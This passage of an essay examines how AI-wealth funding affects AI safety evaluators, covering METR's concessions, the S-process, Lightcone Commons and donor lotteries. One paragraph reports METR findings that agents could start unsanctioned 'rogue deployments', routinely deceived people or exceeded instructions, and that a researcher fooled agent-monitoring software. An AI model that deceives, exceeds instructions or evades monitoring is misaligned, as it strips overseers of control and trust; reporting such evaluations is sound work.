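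Another reply is that the donors hold varied views. Anthropic's employees decide individually where their gifts and the company's match go. They probably disagree a good deal about malaria, animal welfare and which AI research is promising. Their views on whether Anthropic should be building advanced AI at all must be less varied, because people who strongly object do not usually apply for jobs there. Many also want to give through the same few funds. Nobody publishes where the gifts have gone, so this reply is still a guess.

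Some employees who hold shares argue that the shares hardly affect their judgement, and that their colleagues, friends and city affect it far more. They may well be right that the shares matter less, but this is little reassurance, because colleagues at Anthropic would push a person's judgement in much the same direction as shares in Anthropic, and a person cannot reliably notice either influence.

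The best reply is that funded groups have published findings unwelcome to AI companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. That result is awkward for Anthropic, which promotes itself as a safety-focused company, although METR thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

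Those reports also had good news for the companies, such as METR's judgement that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. An evaluator would be no more trustworthy if it always found disaster than if it never did.

METR disclosed the concessions it made to get this access. Any company could silently withdraw from the exercise before approving the use of its private information. Companies could also remove private facts about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributes these choices to its need for "strong working relationships with companies" and says it stands by its conclusions.

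However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, though METR says they had that right under some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes.

METR made these concessions because companies can refuse it access, not because of pressure from a donor. It would have had the same reason to make them if none of its money had come from AI wealth. Critics who focus on the funding may be looking at the weaker of the two pressures. A reader of the report similarly observed that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

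Finally, defenders point to money from governments and from foundations outside effective altruism. METR's list includes both. But the UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund, to which companies also contribute, is tiny compared with what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Some foundations outside the movement also own AI shares. Omidyar Network, together with the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations, bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares when FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake. Any endowment that owns a broad stock-market fund also holds shares in large technology companies. The important distinction is between a donor with 2 per cent of its wealth dependent on one AI company and a donor with 50 per cent.

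### What the safeguards leave unsolved

In a passage Bak-Coleman quotes, METR's conflict-of-interest policy asks staff to write down every potential conflict in full, then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR who read it would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The test is demanding because it covers how a tie looks as well as whether it biased anyone. But METR itself has to judge how an outsider would react, and the passage is about the staff who work on an assessment. Bak-Coleman applies the test to donors and concludes that those ties would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust.

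Passing the test might not win over the public. *Conflict of interest mitigation procedures may have little influence* (2019) reports two experiments about a hypothetical partnership to study the health risks of trans fats. In the first, 1,263 people read about partnerships with different combinations of a company, a university and a campaign group, and with one of three procedures for limiting conflicts of interest. As the title indicates, the procedures may have done little to make the research seem fairer. People might react differently to AI, but evaluators should not expect a policy document to convince the public that their work is fair.

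The simplest rule is to refuse money from AI companies, and METR extends it to their employees. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". METR was apparently less strict in the past. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an older fundraising post by METR's founder, mentions an exception that excluded senior decision-makers and kept the money below half of METR's funding. The new rule could cost METR a great deal, since it shuts out the windfall from Anthropic's staff. Some of that money may still reach METR indirectly. If an engineer gives to a pooled fund and the fund's manager picks METR, the engineer has not directed the gift, although the money still came from Anthropic shares.

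Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated", as in older and larger industries. Financial auditors, for example, take fees from the companies they audit. Fees would make evaluators less dependent on a few philanthropists and would make AI companies pay for checks on their own products. But a company that pays its evaluator can choose a more lenient one next time. Laws require financial audits and punish false ones, but no comparable body of law yet protects an AI evaluator who loses a client.

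Recusal can resolve an individual's conflict of interest, but only if someone else can review the grant. When lawyers at Open Philanthropy decide whether a grant investigator should step aside, they also consider whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. There may not be one in a field where so many experts have worked together. Recusal doesn't help when the conflict belongs to the institution. An investigator married to an Anthropic engineer can hand a grant to a colleague, but if Good Ventures owns Anthropic shares, the colleague's recommendation still goes to Good Ventures for payment.

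Disclosure could be much better. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the date and amount of every donation of at least $70,000, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so readers can see how much the group depends on one donor. METR gives only its donors' names, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects that its six levels of secrecy cover. An evaluator whose donors want anonymity could still publish the share of its budget that comes from its largest donor and the share that comes from donors with large AI holdings. Even with complete disclosure, readers would still have to decide how much to discount the findings because of the conflict of interest.

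Selling the shares would remove the conflict. Anthropic's stock now trades publicly, so Good Ventures could publish a schedule in advance for selling its holding as the restrictions on sales end. But selling could be costly. If the $500 million stake really did grow to $7.7 billion, a foundation that sold everything in early 2025 would have had $7.2 billion less to give away. Its trustees might reasonably ask how many lives or safety projects a cleaner reputation was worth, though that objection would be harder to raise if the shares had crashed.

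Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on donors who hold shares in AI companies, but it would add other pressures. A government may want its own AI companies to beat foreign ones, and ministers who have praised a company may not welcome a report on its failures. Public grants also come slowly and with conditions, as the Future of Humanity Institute found. An evaluator funded half by governments and half by donors would face pressure from both, but the two would be unlikely to object to the same report.

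### If AI share prices fall

The shares that create the conflict also make safety budgets unstable. GiveWell reports that Good Ventures renewed its commitment to GiveWell's programmes partly because the foundation's assets had grown, so investment gains already affect how much it gives. Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI a "derivative" of AI valuations. Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, and Stan notes that this sum depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

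Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Anthropic's model Claude estimated 10 per cent, and one commenter would have guessed higher. The donors are not obviously hedging against such a loss. In March, Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell their shares.

Suppose a foundation has $15 billion, half of it in one AI company, and gives away 5 per cent of its assets each year. It starts by giving $750 million. If the company's shares fall by 80 per cent, the foundation loses $6 billion and its giving drops to $450 million. If it had first sold half of its shares and bought safe bonds, it would lose $3 billion and could still give $600 million.

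One of Chen's commenters suggested that the loss might not matter much, because a crash would probably mean that AI progress had slowed and safety work was less urgent. But that depends on what caused the crash. Chen replied that a government might shut Anthropic down in favour of another company's AI. Anthropic's shares would then collapse while the danger continued, and safety groups would have to cut staff just as a less cautious developer took over.

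The same invented foundation also illustrates roughly how much incentive evaluators have to protect the share price. If a damaging report permanently cut the value of the shares by 10 per cent, the foundation would lose $750 million, or 5 per cent of its assets. A group that received $35 million a year from it would lose about $1.75 million if the foundation cut every grant equally. If the foundation took offence and did not renew the grant, the group would lose all $35 million, 20 times as much. An evaluator worried about money therefore has much more reason to fear annoying its funder than to fear a fall in Anthropic's shares. Selling the shares would not reduce the fear of annoying the funder, which would be just as strong if the foundation's fortune came from an unrelated industry.

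## Rules that separate donors from the choice of projects

A research group has less reason to fear annoying its funder if somebody else decides where the funder's money goes. Jaan Tallinn has given money this way for more than six years through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2026, Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, opened a similar system called Lightcone Commons to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Both systems put evaluators between the donor and the applicants, but the donor still makes the final decision, so the separation is weaker than it first appears.

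### How the S-process divides money

The S stands for "simulation", because evaluators and donors can see how the money would be divided under many different assumptions before they settle on one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes a round roughly like this:

1. Applicants explain their work and what they would do with a grant.
2. Each evaluator draws a curve for each promising project, showing how much good every extra dollar would do. The evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value falls in between.
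3. The evaluators vote on which projects to discuss, argue about them in meetings and revise their curves.
4. The donor draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator, to show how much money to trust that person with.
5. A program hands out the money. The evaluators take turns, and on each turn the next sum goes to the project where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good.
6. The donor looks at the result and may change it. The donor may also fund projects that the process did not recommend.

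Suppose one evaluator has $100,000 to divide between two charities. The first dollar given to Charity X would do 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls linearly to zero at $100,000. Charity Y's first dollar would do 6 units, falling linearly to zero at $120,000. The first $40,000 goes to X, because until then X's next dollar does more good than Y's first. After that, the program keeps the two values equal. X's value falls by one unit for every $10,000 and Y's by one unit for every $20,000, so Y gets two dollars for each dollar that goes to X. The money runs out when both values reach 4, with $60,000 for X and $40,000 for Y.

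X's dollars each did between 10 and 4 units of good, or 7 on average, for a total of 420,000 units. Y's did 5 on average, for a total of 200,000. The table compares this split with other ways of dividing the money.

| Division | To X | To Y | Units of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to X | $100,000 | $0 | 500,000 |
| Equal halves | $50,000 | $50,000 | 612,500 |
| S-process | $60,000 | $40,000 | 620,000 |
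| S-process, if the evaluator wrongly thinks X can use only $50,000 | $36,000 | $64,000 | 576,800 |

An equal split does almost as well as the S-process, so small errors in the curves hardly matter. The evaluator loses much more by overlooking Y, or by misjudging when X will run out of good uses for money.

Real evaluators make the second mistake. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by Zach, an evaluator in the fund's 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague raised some of the limits after Zach objected. Someone who thought they might be that colleague replied that the figures had made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the critique. Zach still guesses that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

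An applicant does not need the support of most evaluators, because the process favours a project that excites one of them over a project that all of them mildly like. This helps researchers with unfashionable ideas, whom a committee would probably reject, and so weakens the selection effect of funding. It also means that one evaluator's bad judgement can get a project funded, as can happen with several independent funders. An evaluator can publicly disown a grant, though nobody did in the second half of 2023, and the donor can still refuse to pay for it.

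### What the donor still decides

Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute were the two donors in that round. The evaluators recommended $223,000 for a group at MIT led by the physicist Max Tegmark, but Tallinn had already given it $1 million on his own. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, and both men sit on its board. Tallinn acted before the round ended, so he was not overruling a recommendation he had seen, and the fund disclosed the grant. Still, the grant shows that a donor can use the S-process for most projects and skip it for a favourite.

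The fund expected to distribute $21.29 million in connection with the round. Of that, $2.51 million (12 per cent) exceeded the evaluators' recommendations, through Tallinn's MIT grant and the quick "speculation grants" that individuals can approve between rounds.

The Future of Life Institute's share also seems to reflect a donor's strong views. About nine-tenths of the roughly $1.5 million listed under its name went to three groups that work on policy, the institute's own main interest. Tallinn's money went to dozens of organisations, including technical laboratories and biosecurity projects. The rules would have let the institute produce this pattern either by trusting evaluators who liked policy work or by changing the amounts at the end.

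Donors and administrators can also influence a round before the evaluators begin. In at least one round, the evaluators first reviewed the fund's goal as its donors, chiefly Tallinn, understood it, and Tallinn was available to answer questions. According to Zach, the fund has recently tested eligibility rules meant partly to limit its funding of "advocacy" projects. There may be good legal reasons for this, since American charities face limits on lobbying. But applicants excluded by these rules don't benefit from the evaluators' independence.

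Zach thinks a strength of the S-process is that it keeps grants responsive to the donors' views without giving much power to anyone else. Tallinn might never have agreed to a system that lacked this feature, but it also means applicants still have a reason to care what Tallinn thinks.

### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process for several donors at once, which is meant to stop them from waiting for each other to give. The organization's *The commons without the tragedy* contrasts donors with investors, who want to be first into a good company because they get more of it for their money. In charity "everyone wants to be last", because a donor who waits may find that others have paid, and can spend the money on something nobody else would fund. The same waiting leads to crowding out.

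Under the cost-sharing rule in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in that round. If a project needs $90,000 and its two supporters are giving away $2 million and $1 million, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. If the smaller donor thinks the project deserves only $60,000, they split that amount into $40,000 and $20,000, and the larger donor pays the remaining $30,000 alone.

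The larger donor can try to cheat by leaving the project off its list. If the smaller donor then pays the whole $90,000, the larger one saves $60,000. But whenever one donor changes its plans, the others may change theirs in response, and the round closes only when everyone has approved the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thinks that people can game the system only in ways that would be obvious to the others. That is probably true of donors whose tastes are well known, but a new donor could drop a project and plausibly claim to have lost interest in it.

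Donors have two months to pay after they approve their grants. If a donor misses the deadline, Habryka will bar them from all later rounds and try to find a replacement.

Donors pay a 5 per cent fee on top of their grants, with discounts for large donors. Lightcone keeps 3 per cent for running the platform, and the other 2 per cent goes to the evaluators whose recommendations the donor followed. On the $90,000 project, the larger donor would pay a fee of $3,000 and the smaller donor $1,500.

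Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. When he announced it, these donors planned to take part:

| Donor | Planned contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million between them |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million |
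| Two smaller donors | About $300,000 between them |

Tallinn and Moskovitz would have supplied about 60 per cent of this money, so the round brought in new donors, but the field still depended on the old ones. Applications closed in late August, and the donors have since decided on the grants. Nobody can yet tell whether those grants were better than what the same people would have funded separately.

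Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well, about 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. Even if Lightcone Commons worked perfectly, the largest donor in the field would still make nearly all of his grants the way he does now.

### Applicants and evaluators

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund for the first time in 2021 and the fourth time in 2026. The evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or less than nine minutes each. Mowshowitz has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and he still felt short of time even though he had assessed many of the applicants before.

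When Zach made a similar complaint, the fund replied that evaluators had to skim all the applications but form an opinion on only 50. That allows 36 minutes for each of the 50, before subtracting any time for meetings. Zach thinks he read no application in full, and says evaluators often relied on AI-written summaries.

When evaluators are hurried, applicants have a reason to make their work look better than it is, since a confident claim takes seconds to read and perhaps an hour to check. Habryka accepts that applicants have an incentive to "pitch themselves aggressively", which often turns evaluation into a contest between applicants and evaluators. One reader of his announcement, who had seen manipulative people win grants, recommended a psychologist's book about such people. Another reader asked Mowshowitz whether applicants should study the projects that usually get money, or whether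 that would be gaming the system.

Mowshowitz says the fund has been unusually successful at discouraging people from gaming the process and at shutting out those who try. He is well placed to see this, but the evaluators can shut out only the applicants they catch gaming it.

The length of the application affects who applies. Zach calls the fund's form exceptionally long and thinks it deters promising projects. The fund answers that a shorter form would bring in more careless applications and distract from the careful ones. A scientist used to American government grants, whose applications can exceed 100 pages, found the fund's form easy by comparison. Lightcone Commons requires answers to only four questions and lets applicants edit them after submitting. Its evaluators don't have to look at every application and may keep to subjects they know.

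Evaluators often know the people they are judging. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* explains that an earlier Lightcone programme, funded mainly by Tallinn, chose about five evaluators partly for their networks. An evaluator with many contacts can check a doubtful claim by calling a friend, and may know that a modest application comes from an excellent researcher. Applicants unknown to the evaluators and their friends do not get this help.

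Some evaluators also run organisations that need grants. The first group at Lightcone Commons included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and Habryka himself. In the 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $410,000 for Lightcone. Caleb Parikh, another evaluator, runs both the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which planned to put about $4 million into the first round. The usual conflict-of-interest rules can stop these people from judging their own organisations, but are less useful when two evaluators each think well of the other's organisation, possibly with good reason.

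Mowshowitz advises donors while raising money for his own charity, Balsa Research, which wants to repeal an American shipping law. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa alongside his charity recommendations and an update on Lightcone Commons. Balsa usually raises about $100,000 a year. The appeal discloses his role, and the cause is unrelated to AI. But someone who wants his support for a project might see a gift to Balsa as a good way to get his attention.

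### How evaluators are paid

An evaluator at Lightcone Commons who directs $3 million in a round earns $60,000. The work takes at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours each quarter, though Habryka expects many evaluators to spend much more.

Unlike the Future Fund's pay for regrantors, this fee does not reward volume for its own sake. Evaluators rank more projects than the available money can fund, and donors decide how much to send through each list, so adding weak projects to the bottom earns nothing. Evaluators earn more by winning the trust of the richest donors. If an evaluator criticises a project that a donor loves, the donor might move $1 million to another evaluator's list, and the first evaluator would lose $20,000 in fees. An honest evaluator will accept the loss, but the evaluators who are best at pleasing donors will direct more money, whatever their motives, so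 the selection effect of funding now applies to evaluators as well as researchers.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators feel free to speak. Zach published his critique before the fund's donors had decided what to pay for, and one commenter could not recall another grantmaker publicly explaining why their own foundation was doing a poor job. Another evaluator from the same round endorsed the critique but had agreed, at the fund's suggestion, not to write about the issue that worried them most until the fund settled its policy in September. The delay may have been an ordinary courtesy, but it kept the criticism private while the policy could still change.

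Lightcone Commons also lets donors give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend at once. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project wins money in the next round, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Direct grants reach people within weeks, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund, apart from its own quick grants, takes five months from its deadline to a decision. The refund also rewards direct grantors for predicting what the evaluators will like, so a grantor who backs something the evaluators do not understand will probably run out of money. Habryka encourages donors to repay part of the cost of near misses and to give larger budgets to people whose past grants turn out well, which should help if donors do it.

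### Who picks the evaluators

According to Habryka's announcement, a person can become an evaluator at Lightcone Commons only if a donor brings them or Habryka personally selects them. Habryka therefore decides which evaluators a donor without contacts can choose from. All seven evaluators he first announced were already well known among rationalists or in AI safety. They disagree about a great deal, but a donor comparing them might not find anyone who thinks the danger of extinction from AI is negligible.

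Habryka cannot veto what evaluators recommend or what donors fund, although he can decline to handle a particular payment for them. Donors who dislike his choices can bring their own evaluators, and he plans to release the software so that others can run their own version. He also hopes to recruit more widely, and the people he would like to add include a journalist and a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

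Whether donors look beyond his choices will depend on how much time they have. Habryka estimates that a donor who already trusts an evaluator can finish in two or three hours, while choosing among unfamiliar evaluators takes about ten and choosing projects directly takes about 50. An engineer at Anthropic with a demanding job is unlikely to spend 50 hours on this every three months, so most new donors will probably pick from the evaluators already there.

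New donors who let evaluators choose projects face somewhat less social pressure, because they can refer a pushy acquaintance to the application form. But the acquaintance may then try to charm the evaluator. Mowshowitz worries that this could happen to him, although he says it has not happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Using evaluators therefore moves part of the donor's influence to the people who choose the evaluators and leaves the rest with the donor. This can still be worthwhile. Under the S-process, several people with reputations to protect have to write down what they think of a project, so a donor who ignores them does so knowingly. An applicant whose work annoys one donor may also find another in the same round. But the protection is incomplete. Donors at Lightcone Commons can read every application by default, so a critic of Moskovitz who applies there has to assume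 that he will see it.

Outsiders could measure much of the donors' remaining influence if they could compare what evaluators first recommended with what donors finally funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets evaluators publish the first and final versions of their curves. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* explains that evaluators there may publish their ranked lists and how much of each recommendation the donors filled. Both leave publication up to each evaluator. If they required it, anyone could work out how many dollars the donors had moved, and towards what. Required publication would cause low-ranked applicants some embarrassment and might make evaluators less frank. The comparison would also miss cases where an evaluator had already adjusted the first version to suit a donor.

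### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery avoids the question of who picks the evaluators by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose 20 people each put in $5,000, and a random draw gives one of them the right to decide where all $100,000 goes. Each person has a one in 20 chance of directing 20 times as much money, so on average they direct the same amount as before. Habryka estimates that choosing projects directly takes a donor 50 hours, so 20 careful donors would need 1,000 hours in total, while a lottery winner needs only 50. Applicants can't court the winner before the draw because nobody knows who it will be.

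Effective altruists have run such lotteries for years, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether the winners choose better than the losers would have. The lotteries also do little to limit the influence of large donors. In a fair draw, each person's chance of winning is proportional to the money they put in, so if Tallinn put $10 million into a lottery with those 20 people, he would have a 99% chance of winning.

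### Long unrestricted grants

A donor can also choose a recipient once and then leave it alone for years. An institute funded by one-year grants faces nine renewal decisions in ten years, but only one if the grants last five years. With longer grants, its director has fewer occasions to shelve a paper the donor might dislike, and can hire people for projects that will take years to produce results. But if the institute wastes the money, the donor may have to wait until the grant runs out to stop funding it.

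The best evidence comes from biology. In 2011 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who had ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute funds people for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, while the ordinary grants have shorter review cycles and more closely defined projects. The Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new subjects more often, but they also published more papers that drew few citations. The institute chooses exceptional people, so some of the difference may be due to their talent rather than the grants. The study also measured citations rather than independence from the funder, and the scientists had no living donor to offend, since Howard Hughes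 had died in 1976.

A donor that gives unrestricted money still chooses who receives it. In October, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced unrestricted grants totalling $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The recipients may use any company's AI tools or none. But the foundation chose them for a programme on how AI can help communities, so a local newspaper that wanted to investigate harm done by chatbots might reasonably hesitate to apply.

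Even with a long grant, the fear of losing money returns as the end approaches. A funder can reduce it by deciding on renewal two years before the grant ends and promising any group it drops one more year at half the usual funding. The group would then have three years to find another funder.
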